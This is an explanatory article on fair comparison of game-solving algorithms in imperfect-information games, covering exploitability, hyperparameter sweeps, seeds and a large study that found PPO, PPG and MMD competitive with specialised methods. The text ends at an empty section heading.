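# How to compare game-solving algorithms fairly: default settings, tuning effort, training budgets and seeds

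## What a game-solving algorithm is and what can be adjusted in it

A game-solving algorithm computes or learns a strategy for playing a game well. Such algorithms exist for poker, Liar's Dice (a bluffing game about hidden dice), the board game Stratego and many smaller games. Papers that introduce a new algorithm usually compare it with some older ones by training them all and reporting which came out strongest. These comparisons are hard to run fairly because every algorithm has settings that somebody must choose, training has to stop at some point, and chance affects every run. A change in any of these can change the ranking, which is one reason the largest comparison so far, with 7,000 training runs, contradicted much of what earlier papers had reported.

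### Games with hidden information

The games in question have two players and are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. They are also imperfect-information games, in which a player cannot see everything that matters. In poker, players cannot see each other's cards. In Dark Hex, a version of the board game Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board without seeing where the other has moved. Simultaneous moves also count as hidden information, so rock-paper-scissors belongs to the class and is the smallest useful example.

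An *information state* is everything a player knows when choosing a move. In poker, this is the player's own cards, any cards on the table and the bets so far. A strategy, which reinforcement learning papers call a policy, gives a probability for each legal move at each information state. Leduc poker, a toy version with six cards, has 936 information states, few enough to store a strategy as a table. Dark Hex on a 3-by-3 board has about six million. For games that large or larger, researchers usually train a neural network instead, because it can produce a reasonable move in situations that did not come up in training.

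The probabilities are essential because in some games an opponent can exploit a predictable player. In chess a player loses nothing by having one fixed best move for each position, but in rock-paper-scissors a player who always plays the same move loses every round to anyone who has noticed. The only strategy an opponent can't exploit is to pick among the three moves at random, each with probability one third. Poker players need to bluff for the same reason, since opponents soon learn to fold to a player who bets only with good cards.

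A *best response* is the strategy that wins the most against a fixed opponent. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, one per player, that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

Naive self-play, the obvious way to look for an equilibrium, can fail badly in games with hidden information. It takes a reinforcement learning algorithm (one that learns by trial and reward) designed for a single player, has it play every side, and trains it against itself. Some of these algorithms cannot represent a random strategy. DQN, for example, learns to estimate the value of each move and then picks the move with the highest estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) trained DQN in self-play on Leduc poker and found the resulting strategy highly exploitable.

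Algorithms that can randomise have a different problem, which is that their strategies can cycle. Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors lean towards rock. Each learns that paper does better and shifts to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that for a broad class of learning rules in zero-sum games, almost every path of strategies returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, extended the result to games with a sequence of moves, for equilibria that give every move some probability. The average of the strategies along the path approaches an equilibrium, but the players' current strategies need not, and averaging neural networks is awkward.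 Much of the work on game-solving algorithms is about how to compute that average or do without it.

### Exploitability

The usual yardstick for a strategy in these games is its *exploitability*: how much a best response wins against it on average. Write $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ for the average payoff to player 1 when player 1 uses strategy $\pi_1$ and player 2 uses $\pi_2$. Then, in the form that Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) use in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*,

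$$\operatorname{expl}(\pi)=\frac{\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1',\pi_2)\;-\;\min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1,\pi_2')}{2}.$$

The first term is the payoff of a best response played from the first seat against $\pi_2$. The second is the lowest payoff $\pi_1$ can get, which occurs against a best response in the second seat, and its negative is the opponent's gain. Dividing by two gives the average over the seats.

Take a player who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. Against this player:

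- always rock wins a quarter of the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0;
- always paper wins half and loses a quarter, for an average of +0.25;
- always scissors wins a quarter and loses half, for an average of −0.25.

Paper is the best response and earns 0.25 a round. If both players use the same strategy, the formula gives (0.25 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.25. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, and playing each move equally often has an exploitability of 0.

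Averaging over the two seats matters in games that favour one of them. In 3x3 Dark Hex the first player has a strategy that always wins, so even a perfect second player loses every game against it. With perfect play in both seats, a best response earns 1 from the first seat and −1 from the second, so the exploitability is zero. A strategy pair with zero exploitability cannot lose on average to any opponent over an equal number of games in each seat. It may still win less from a weak opponent than a riskier strategy would. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing each move with equal probability only breaks even against a player who always plays rock.

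Not all papers divide by two. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, add up the two players' gains, call the sum NashConv, and note that it is called exploitability in two-player games. By that convention, the half-rock player scores 0.5. Rudolph and colleagues include the factor of one half when they define the measure but omit it in the appendix on their software. Anyone comparing figures across papers must first check whether each figure has been halved.

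### The algorithms that researchers compare

**Fictitious play** dates from 1951. Each player repeatedly works out a best response to the opponent's average behaviour so far, and in two-player zero-sum games the averages converge to an equilibrium. Heinrich and Silver's neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) replaces the exact calculations with two neural networks. One learns an approximate best response by reinforcement learning from a memory of recent play. The other approximates the average strategy by learning to imitate the first network's past choices, using a second memory that holds a sample of that network's whole history. At the start of each training game, the player picks one of the two networks to follow. In the original experiments, it picked the best-response network 10% of the time, which supplied the second memory with new examples.

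**Double oracle** starts from a short list of strategies for each player. It solves the game restricted to those lists, finds each player's best response to that solution, adds it to that player's list and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, if it starts from rock, it adds paper, then scissors, and only then can it find the even mixture of all three. Lanctot and colleagues point out that in the worst case the list has to grow until it contains every strategy in the game. Their own algorithm, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), trains each best response by reinforcement learning and simulates games between the listed strategies to estimate how they fare against one another. Each addition therefore requires a whole training run and more simulations. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies the simulations as the main use of computing power.

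**Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR)** keeps a running total, for each move at every information state, of how much better the player would have done by choosing that move than by following the current strategy. This total is the move's regret. CFR weights each contribution by the probability that chance and the opponent's moves lead to that state, then plays moves in proportion to their positive regret. It does not need to compute best responses. The average strategy approaches an equilibrium, with exploitability shrinking at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of iterations. Basic CFR is tabular, meaning it stores separate numbers for every information state, and it goes through the entire game on each iteration. According to *ESCHER* (McAleer, Farina and colleagues, 2022), every superhuman poker program has used some advanced variant of CFR.

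**ESCHER** is a neural version of CFR for games too large to go through in full. Earlier versions learned from sampled games and divided by the probability of reaching a situation to correct for the sampling. That probability is often tiny, so the estimates varied widely and the networks had trouble learning from them. McAleer and colleagues instead train a network to predict the value of each full game history, including hidden cards or pieces, and compute the regrets from its predictions. They choose the learning player's sample moves from a fixed distribution, which removes the need for the division. In dark chess, a large game, ESCHER beat NFSP and DREAM, an earlier neural CFR method, in over 90% of games.

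**Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD)** is designed to stop the cycling. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps that the method repeats. It changes the game's rewards to penalise a player for straying from a reference strategy, lets the players learn in this altered game until their strategies settle, which they provably do, and then makes the resulting strategy the new reference. The paper illustrates this with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so at equilibrium each plays heads half the time. Starting from a reference that plays heads 99.9% of the time, the first round settles with one player on 89.6% heads and the other on 26.3%. Both are still some way from 50%, but repeated rounds provably converge to the equilibrium.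 A version that uses a neural network won 42 of 50 ranked Stratego matches against strong human players.

**Policy gradient methods** adjust a strategy directly towards higher reward. The best known is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which was not designed for games with hidden information. It plays a batch of games, raises the probability of moves that turned out better than expected, lowers that of moves that turned out worse, then discards the batch and plays another. To keep training stable, PPO adds an entropy bonus, which rewards the strategy for staying random, and a clipping rule, which removes the incentive to change a move's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. If that proportion is 10% and the strategy chose a move half the time, the update has no incentive to raise the move's probability above 55%.

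**Phasic policy gradient (PPG)** is a relative of PPO that alternates between two training phases. In the policy phase, it works much like PPO. In the auxiliary phase, it trains the networks further to predict how games will turn out, with a penalty that keeps the strategy from drifting. In the version Rudolph and colleagues started from, each policy phase has 32 rounds and each auxiliary phase passes over the stored data six times.

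**Magnetic mirror descent (MMD)** comes from Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum …*. At each information state, it replaces the current strategy $\pi_t$ with

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi}\,q_t(A)\;-\;\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)\;-\;\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

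Here $q_t(A)$ is the estimated value of move $A$, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The first term favours moves with higher estimated values. The second pulls the new strategy towards a fixed strategy $\rho$, the *magnet*, with a strength $\alpha$ called the temperature. The third keeps the new strategy close to the old one, and a smaller step size $\eta$ keeps it closer.

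A single update in rock-paper-scissors shows what the magnet does. Suppose both players start from the half-rock strategy, $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are both 1 for easy arithmetic, and the magnet gives every move equal probability. The values of rock, paper and scissors are 0, 0.25 and −0.25, as before. The rule gives a new strategy of about 41% rock, 33% paper and 26% scissors, and exploitability falls from 0.25 to about 0.16. With the magnet switched off ($\alpha=0$), the same update gives 49%, 32% and 19%, and exploitability rises to about 0.30. It rises because the players move away from scissors, which does badly against the current strategy, and playing less scissors makes them easier to beat with paper.

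The example makes MMD look somewhat better than it usually does, because in rock-paper-scissors the magnet sits exactly on the equilibrium. In most games it doesn't, and its pull leaves the final strategy slightly away from the equilibrium. MMD with a fixed magnet moves toward a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player gives up some winnings to play more randomly. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that its exploitability therefore stays above zero however long it trains. Sokota and colleagues got closer to a true equilibrium in small games by weakening the magnet over time or letting it trail behind the current strategy. *NashDreamer* reports that no proof is known that either remedy converges.

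PPO has counterparts to all three terms. It also maximises expected reward. Its entropy bonus corresponds to the magnet term, because when the magnet gives equal probability to each of $n$ moves, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)$ equals $\log n$ minus the entropy of $\pi$, so penalising the divergence is the same as rewarding entropy. Its clipping rule limits the size of each update, as the third term does. Rudolph and colleagues implemented MMD by adding one term to their PPO code. They reasoned that if MMD does well in these games, PPO should too, given suitable settings, and that previous authors may not have found those settings.

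### What somebody has to choose

A *hyperparameter* is a setting chosen before training rather than learned by the algorithm. The PPO hyperparameters below are the ones Rudolph and colleagues varied. The values come from OpenSpiel, the standard software library for research on games of this kind.

| Hyperparameter | What it sets | Value in OpenSpiel |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Size of each adjustment to the network | 0.00025 |
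| Steps per rollout | Moves collected from each parallel game before an update | 128 |
| Minibatches | Number of pieces into which PPO cuts a batch | 4 |
| Update epochs | Passes over each batch | 4 |
| Clipping coefficient | How far one update may usefully shift a move's probability | 0.1 |
| Entropy coefficient | How strongly training rewards randomness | 0.01 |
| Value coefficient | Weight on learning to predict results | 0.5 |
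| Maximum gradient norm | Cap on any single adjustment | 0.5 |

The settings work together. With eight games running in parallel, 128 steps from each make a batch of 1,024 moves. PPO splits the batch into four pieces and goes over it four times, adjusting the network 16 times per batch. Halving the steps per rollout would double the number of adjustments for the same amount of play, but each would be based on half as many moves. The table leaves out other choices, such as the shape of the network.

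A *configuration* is a choice of values for all of an algorithm's hyperparameters. A hyperparameter's *default* is its value in the published code or paper, and the last column of the table lists the defaults. Defaults are not guaranteed to work well, since they were often chosen for a different task. Two libraries can also ship the same algorithm with different defaults.

A *sweep* means training an algorithm under many configurations to find good ones. Trying every combination is rarely possible, since seven values for each of the eight hyperparameters above would make 5,764,801 configurations. Researchers try a sample or vary only a few settings. When Heinrich and Silver needed a DQN opponent for NFSP, they tried all twelve combinations of three learning rates, two starting levels of exploration and two kinds of memory, and kept the best. They tried nine configurations of NFSP itself by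 hand in the much larger game of Limit Texas Hold'em.

The *step budget* is the number of game moves an algorithm may train on, often ten million in the studies discussed here. The *tuning budget* is the number of configurations tried multiplied by the number of steps each is trained for. Trying fifty configurations of PPO for ten million steps each takes 500 million steps, most of which are left out if a paper reports only the final run.

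Last, the *seed* is the number that starts a run's random number generator. In PPO it determines the network's initial values, the deal of the cards, the moves sampled from the strategy and the order in which training goes through a batch. Two runs of the same configuration with different seeds can produce quite different results. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of players in a simple game of laser tag, changing only the seed between runs. Players who had trained together earned 30.44 points on average, while players from different runs earned 20.03 when matched with each other.

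### What a result belongs to

Researchers define an algorithm in mathematics, as with the update rule for MMD above, but they test a program, with a configuration, running on another program that implements the task. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) names this problem in its title. Castro's evidence comes mostly from Atari video games, but the problem also applies to games like poker. For example, the option that decides whether losing a life ends a training episode has a large effect on DQN's scores, and it is off by default in two popular libraries and on in two others. Rainbow, an improved DQN, scored lower than a newer method in a published comparison, but turned out to be considerably stronger than that method once other researchers had tuned it properly. The mathematics did not change in either case. Castro interprets this literature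 as showing that performance often depends more on hyperparameters than on an algorithm's mathematical properties.

In the paper that introduced MMD, Sokota and colleagues compared it with NFSP and PPO in 3x3 Abrupt Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, both of which hide the opponent's moves. They report that they tuned MMD's temperature and step size and otherwise left every algorithm at its defaults. MMD won by a wide margin, while PPO did not reliably improve with more training. But their PPO came from the RLlib library, where the default entropy coefficient is zero, according to Rudolph and colleagues. So PPO apparently ran without any counterpart to the magnet, the part of MMD that keeps the players' strategies from cycling.

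The experiment is a sound comparison of two particular programs. One was MMD, written as a modification of RLlib's PPO, with a tuned temperature and step size. The other was RLlib's unmodified PPO with its default settings. Each trained for ten million steps on particular seeds. But the paper's abstract attributes the result to the algorithm, as most abstracts in the field do.

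## A full example: seven algorithms, five games and 7,000 training runs

If PPO lost to MMD because it had no entropy bonus, PPO with better settings should do well in these games and might even beat the specialised algorithms. Rudolph and colleagues tested this by training seven algorithms on five games, with the same number of configurations, steps and seeds for each. PPO, PPG and MMD came out ahead of the other four.

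The team posted a first version in February 2025, with four games and 5,600 training runs. The final version, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in April 2026, adds a fifth game and has 7,000 runs in total. The team includes Samuel Sokota, who introduced MMD, and Gabriele Farina, who helped design ESCHER, so it had a stake in algorithms on both sides of the comparison.

### Why PPO might have looked weak

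The experiments test the policy gradient hypothesis, which is that in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, well-tuned policy gradient methods similar to MMD do at least as well as deep learning versions of fictitious play, double oracle and CFR. If it is true, people who now use these specialised algorithms for network security or radar jamming could switch to simpler methods.

PPO had usually lost when other researchers tried it in these games. Rudolph and colleagues consider two explanations. One is that MMD really is better, because it limits the size of each update with a KL penalty, whereas PPO uses clipping. They accept that this difference matters for tabular algorithms, which need high precision, but doubt that it matters much for neural networks, since earlier experiments found no clear advantage for one way of limiting updates over another.

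The other explanation, which they favour, is that nobody had given PPO good settings. Tuning takes a lot of time and computation, and a researcher who is proposing a new algorithm has little to gain from making an old one look strong. Many researchers also believed that PPO could not work in games with hidden information. Someone who believes this will probably take a bad result as confirmation and stop tuning.

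Two further reasons are more technical. First, many papers judged PPO by its results in matches against other algorithms. A configuration that beats one opponent may lose to another, as rock beats scissors but loses to paper, so it is hard to tell which configuration is best. Second, MMD's good results came with much more entropy regularisation than is usual in single-player tasks, so a search around the usual values could easily have missed the values that work well.

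Sokota gave another reason in MIT News' *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (June 2026), saying that the field "hadn't done the engineering work" needed to evaluate its algorithms rigorously. Before this study, hardly anyone could compute exact exploitability in games of this size, so the team first had to write software to do it.

All of these reasons are plausible, but the experiment tests only whether good settings for PPO exist, not why earlier researchers missed them.

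### The games and the code

Four of the games use a 3-by-3 board, and the players cannot see each other's moves. These games are Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, 3x3 Dark Hex and an "abrupt" version of each. A player who picks a cell that the opponent already occupies picks again in the ordinary version but loses the turn in the abrupt version.

In the fifth game, Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice. The players then take turns making rising bids about all four dice, such as "two dice showing four", until one calls the other a liar, which ends the game and reveals the dice. Each of the five games has between 6 million and 27 million information states, thousands of times as many as Leduc poker.

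The team wanted at least one algorithm from each family. They chose NFSP for fictitious play, PSRO for double oracle and ESCHER for CFR, along with PPO, PPG and MMD. The seventh is R-NaD, which they class as a non-standard policy gradient method.

They also wanted code that came from a reliable outside source and needed few changes, because a programming error in a rival algorithm looks just like a weakness of the algorithm. NFSP, PSRO, R-NaD and PPO came from OpenSpiel, PPG came from the CleanRL library, and ESCHER came from its designers' repository. MMD was the team's PPO code with one added term.

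Some rewriting was unavoidable. The team moved NFSP from one neural network framework to another, replaced the DQN component inside PSRO with a version for the same framework, and adapted PPO and PPG to play against themselves. They then checked two of the programs against earlier results:

- The rewritten NFSP matched the exploitability of the original on Leduc poker, over two seeds.
- After ten million steps, their MMD reached an estimated exploitability of about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in 3x3 Abrupt Dark Hex. Sokota and colleagues had reported 0.15 and 0.20.

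The MMD check also covers most of the PPO code, because the two programs share it. The team reports no check for PPG or PSRO. This hardly matters for PPG, because its results were so close to PPO's that a serious error is unlikely. A check would have been more useful for PSRO, because it did badly.

### Finding good settings

The first round of training was a sweep. For each algorithm, the team created fifty configurations by changing the default values at random. For every hyperparameter in the sweep, they drew a whole number $N$ between −3 and 3 and computed

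$$\text{new value}=\text{default}\times 2^{N}.$$

Each hyperparameter can therefore take seven values, from an eighth of its default to eight times its default. For example, if the draws for PPO's learning rate and steps per rollout are −2 and 1, the learning rate falls from 0.00025 to 0.0000625 and the steps per rollout rise from 128 to 256. The other six hyperparameters each get an independent draw.

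Multiplication doesn't work for a hyperparameter that has to stay between 0 and 1 and has a default close to 1. In such cases the team raised the default to the power $2^N$. A default of 0.9 would then range from 0.43 to 0.99, whereas multiplying it by eight would give 7.2. They also capped the size of NFSP's two memories. The larger one, which stores examples for the average strategy, could be at most twice its default size because of memory limits.

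The defaults came from the published code or papers, with a few deliberate exceptions. Every algorithm got the same network, with three fully connected layers of 512 units, and the same optimiser, Adam, which updates the network during training. Using the same network stops an algorithm from winning merely because its network is bigger, although it could hurt an algorithm that works better with a different one. The team also gave PPO, PPG and MMD a default entropy coefficient of 0.05, taken from the earlier work on MMD, instead of the 0.01 in OpenSpiel's PPO.

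Each configuration then trained for ten million steps on each of three seeds in every game. The study had 350 configurations in total, or fifty per algorithm, so each algorithm evidently used the same fifty in all five games.

A sweep like this almost never tries an algorithm exactly as published. For PPO, all eight draws would have to be zero, which happens less than once in five million configurations. The number of hyperparameters in the sweep also ranges from seven for R-NaD to fifteen for PPG, so fifty configurations explore some algorithms more thinly than others.

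### Testing the best settings again

For each algorithm and game, the team ranked the fifty configurations by their average exploitability at the end of training and kept the best five. Reporting the averages from that ranking would have made these five look better than they were. Even if all fifty configurations were equally good, some would have ranked at the top because their three seeds were lucky.

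So they trained the five finalists again from scratch, on ten new seeds each, because a configuration that was selected through luck would not be expected to do as well on new seeds. The results of this second round include all five finalists, not just the best.

| Round | Configurations per algorithm and game | Seeds | Runs per algorithm and game | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 50 | 3 | 150 | 5,250 |
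| Evaluation | 5 | 10 | 50 | 1,750 |

The totals are multiplied by 35 because the study ran seven algorithms in five games. Three quarters of the runs went into finding good settings. The study took over 345,000 CPU hours, or 39 years on a single CPU, with an average of about 49 CPU hours per run. Adding an eighth algorithm on the same terms would take another 1,000 runs, or roughly 49,000 CPU hours if it trained at the average speed.

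### Results by exploitability

PPO, PPG and MMD had the lowest exploitability overall and were roughly level with one another. NFSP and R-NaD matched them or came close in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was not competitive in any of the five games.

MIT News reported that networks trained with policy gradient methods scored better than those trained with algorithms based on game theory. That is generally right, but it leaves out the cases where NFSP and R-NaD did about as well.

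In all four board games, PSRO's median configuration in the sweep had an exploitability of about 0.99 or 1, where 1 means that an opponent who knows the strategy wins every game. Yet in 3x3 Dark Hex, several PSRO configurations found a perfect strategy on some seeds and failed on others.

The rules of 3x3 Dark Hex probably explain this. The first player has a strategy that always wins, so a best response from the first seat earns 1 against any second player, good or bad. The exploitability formula then reduces to

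$$\operatorname{expl}(\pi)=\frac{1-\min_{\pi_2'}J(\pi_1,\pi_2')}{2},$$

which depends only on how well the first player's strategy holds up. The game also has no dice, cards or draws. If the first player uses a strategy with no randomness, then either it beats every opponent or some opponent beats it every time, so its exploitability is exactly 0 or exactly 1. PSRO builds its mixtures out of strategies that DQN has learned, and these have no randomness. If one of these happens to be the always-winning strategy, PSRO can put all its weight on it and solve the game. The other four games have no such shortcut.

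The team chose finalists by average score, so unstable results like these also affected the ranking. Lower scores are better, so a configuration that scores 0 on one seed and 1 on the other two averages 0.67 and ranks below one that scores 0.6 every time. This is reasonable if you can train only once. Someone who could train ten times, measure each strategy and keep the best would prefer the unstable configuration.

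### Results in matches

The team also had the algorithms play each other. From each finalist's ten runs they took the one with the lower median exploitability, which is the fifth best of the ten, so that a typical run would represent the configuration. They computed the average results exactly, with each side moving first in half of the games. This is what PPO won per game, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1:

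| Game | Against NFSP | Against ESCHER | Against PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 3x3 Dark Hex | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| 3x3 Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

In a game without draws, such as Liar's Dice, a result of 0.09 means that PPO won 54.5% of the time, and 0.49 means that it won 74.5%. MMD's and PPG's results against these three opponents were within 0.04 of PPO's. When the three policy gradient methods played each other, every result was within 0.03 of zero. Rudolph and colleagues report that R-NaD came close to matching them in some games but not in others.

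NFSP was clearly the best of PPO's three competitors in the table. It came closest to PPO in Liar's Dice and Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, and it beat PSRO in every game. PSRO was usually the weakest, but it narrowly beat ESCHER in 3x3 Dark Hex.

ESCHER's result against PPO in 3x3 Dark Hex is worse than it looks. PPO averaged 0.52 over the two seats. The most it could have scored moving first is 1, so it must have averaged at least about 0.04 moving second. ESCHER therefore lost more than half of the games in which it moved first and could have forced a win.

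In McAleer and colleagues' dark chess matches, ESCHER beat NFSP easily. Here it lost to NFSP in four of the five games and won the other, Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, by only 0.02. Dark chess is a far larger game and the two studies tuned their algorithms differently, so both results may be correct. But either result alone would give a reader the wrong idea of how the two algorithms compare.

In the four-game version, Rudolph and colleagues also entered a nearly perfect strategy, computed with a tabular form of CFR. PPO, PPG and MMD generally won more against PSRO than this strategy did. This is possible because an equilibrium strategy need not take full advantage of an opponent's mistakes. The team suggests that the entropy bonus may push the policy gradient methods towards a kind of equilibrium that does better against weak play.

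### How far the results go

Rudolph and colleagues write that their experiments "unambiguously support" the hypothesis, but that they do not claim to have established it. Both statements are reasonable. One good configuration is enough to show that PPO can do well in a game, but it is much harder to show that NFSP can't do better than PPO, because a search may miss a good configuration that exists.

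A sweep of this size could miss good settings. If one in twenty of the possible NFSP configurations were excellent, fifty random draws would miss all of them about 8% of the time. If only one in a hundred were, the figure would be about 61%. The team also says that good settings for the losing algorithms might require changing many defaults at once, or using values far outside the range of the sweep.

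The learning rates may be an example. The default for NFSP and for the DQN inside PSRO was 0.01, forty times PPO's default. The lowest value in their sweep was 0.00125, and most of PPO's range lies below that. The right learning rate depends on the optimiser, and the team required every algorithm to use Adam. If NFSP and PSRO need a learning rate like PPO's when they use Adam, the sweep could not have found it. I would want this tested before concluding much about either algorithm.

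The sweep also left out every non-numeric choice, such as the type of optimiser or PSRO's rule for selecting which earlier strategies to train against.

The team that tuned the specialised algorithms had predicted that they would lose. They acknowledge this and ask readers to examine their tuning closely. Random draws and equal numbers of runs left them little room to favour one side during the sweep, but they still had to choose its starting point. The entropy coefficient of 0.05 came from work on MMD that had used two of the same games, and it was in the range that worked best. That gave PPO, PPG and MMD a head start. ESCHER had a similar advantage, since most of its defaults were its designers' own settings for Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and a larger Dark Hex, but it still did badly. NFSP's defaults came mostly from an example for Leduc poker, a much smaller game.

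The study also tested only one algorithm from each specialised family. It used the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, from 2016 and 2017, and researchers have since published dozens of variants, especially of PSRO, any of which might do better. Testing three policy gradient algorithms gave that family three chances to produce a winner, though this made little difference because all three did about equally well.

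The choice of games also limits the findings. In the four-game version, the team noted that the games were all alike. Players place pieces on a 3-by-3 board, the hidden information is the opponent's moves, there is no chance, and the only reward comes at the end. Liar's Dice, the fifth game, differs in most of these respects, since the dice are random and the bids are public. The policy gradient methods stayed ahead there too, which is some evidence that their success doesn't depend on the board games. But five games are still few, and the order of the weaker algorithms already changes among them. The team does not expect the same ranking to hold in every game with hidden information.

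Finally, the results compare the algorithms after ten million steps. Preliminary experiments suggested that all seven were still improving at that point, so more training might change the order. Because the team kept the entropy coefficient constant within each MMD run, MMD would generally settle some distance from the equilibrium. An algorithm that learns more slowly but keeps getting closer to the equilibrium could eventually overtake MMD, but these runs are too short to show whether any of the other six would.

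## Deciding what the comparison should show: performance as shipped, after tuning, or with one setting for every game

Rudolph and colleagues tuned every algorithm separately in every game, so their results show how the algorithms compare after a fairly large search for good settings. This suits the policy gradient hypothesis, which is about well-tuned algorithms. The results are less useful to someone who wants to run OpenSpiel's code unchanged, or who has a new game and can do only a few training runs.

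"Which algorithm is best?" can mean at least four things:

| Question | Who needs the answer | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Which is best at its defaults? | People who run a library's code unchanged | Train each published configuration, unaltered, on many seeds |
| Which is best after heavy tuning on each game? | Researchers who want to know what an algorithm can do at all; teams with one game and a large budget | Run a large sweep in every game, then retrain the winners on new seeds |
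| Which is best after a small, stated amount of tuning? | People with a new game and enough computing power for a few runs | Fix the number and length of the trials in advance, and average over many such small sweeps |
| Which is best with one configuration for all games? | People who work with many games, or who can't measure strength well enough to tune in each | Find the configuration with the best average across the games, then retrain it on new seeds |

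The answers can easily differ. In this invented example, algorithms A and B each have three possible configurations. The numbers are exploitabilities, so lower is better.

| Configuration | Game X | Game Y | Game Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (default) | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| A2 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| A3 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| B1 (default) | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
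| B2 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| B3 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

With default settings, B wins with an average of 0.32 against 0.42. If users can try one other configuration in each game and keep the better result, A wins with an average of about 0.20 against 0.23, because both of A's alternatives are good in every game, while each of B's helps in only one. If users can choose from all three configurations in each game, B wins again, with 0.14 against 0.18. If they must use the same configuration in all three games, A wins with 0.19 against 0.32.

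Here the same algorithm wins whichever alternative the users try. In a real sweep the choice can matter a great deal, so the test for small budgets needs to average over many possible small sweeps. In 3x3 Abrupt Dark Hex, for example, the median PSRO configuration in the sweep by Rudolph and colleagues did as badly as possible, but the best tenth reached an exploitability of about 0.75 or lower. Someone who tried only one random configuration would probably conclude that PSRO learns nothing in this game.

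### Choosing one configuration for all games

Most of the methods for answering these questions come from single-agent reinforcement learning, in which one learner balances a pole or controls a simulated robot and has no opponent. Researchers there call each task an environment. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a procedure for comparing algorithms that must each use one configuration everywhere:

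1. Train every configuration in every environment on a few seeds, such as three.
2. Put the results on a common scale. Each result's new score is the share of all results in that environment, from every algorithm and configuration, that were worse. A score of 0.25 means that a run beat a quarter of the others.
3. Average each configuration's scores over the environments, and keep the configuration with the highest average.
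4. Retrain that configuration on many more seeds, such as 100, in every environment.

Without the second step, environments with large rewards would dominate the average. Exploitability in Rudolph's five games always lies between 0 and 1, but the step would still be useful there, because 0.2 might be an excellent result in one game and a poor one in another.

To test the procedure, Patterson and colleagues ran four algorithms on six small control tasks, with 250 runs of every configuration. They then simulated 10,000 papers by drawing small samples from these runs, and compared each paper's ranking of the algorithms with the ranking from the full data. When each algorithm was tuned separately in each task with three runs per configuration, the ranking was wrong in 47% of the simulated papers for Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum) and 54% for Cliff World (walking along a cliff edge).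 With 30 runs, the error rates were still 22% and 14%. When each algorithm used the same configuration in every task, chosen with three runs, the overall ranking was correct in all 10,000.

These figures make the new procedure look better than it is. The error rates are for the order within a single task, whereas the perfect record is for the average over six tasks, which is easier to get right. The perfect record also relied on 250 runs of each chosen configuration. Patterson and colleagues accept that their procedure is less reliable for individual tasks. However, the whole experiment would take about 1,762 CPU hours, compared with 2,208 for separate tuning with ten runs per configuration.

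DeepQ, a close relative of DQN, looked reliable when it was tuned separately for each task, but with one configuration for all six it did worse than choosing moves at random in Cliff World and in Lunar Lander, where the learner has to land a spacecraft.

To save computation, researchers have often tuned algorithms on a few Atari games and used the resulting settings for all of them. When Patterson and colleagues picked two of their six tasks at random for tuning, with three seeds per configuration, only about 40% of the imitation papers ranked the algorithms correctly.

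That makes it less likely that a configuration chosen on known games will work in a new one. The four-step procedure doesn't test this, because it chooses and evaluates the configuration on the same environments. A better test would choose the configuration on all the games but one, then evaluate it on the game left out.

Patterson and colleagues also used their procedure to test a disputed claim that DDPG, an algorithm for controlling robots, explores better when the random variations in its movements are correlated over time. They tried 36 configurations on 28 tasks, then trained the chosen ones 30 times on each task. Overall, they found no meaningful difference. Correlated noise did better in 10 of the 28 tasks, so a researcher who tested only a few tasks could have concluded that either version was better.

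The procedure does not remove the advantage of a large computing budget. Patterson and colleagues point out that a laboratory promoting its own algorithm could still tune it more than the others, or repeat the whole procedure several times.

### Measuring how much an algorithm depends on tuning

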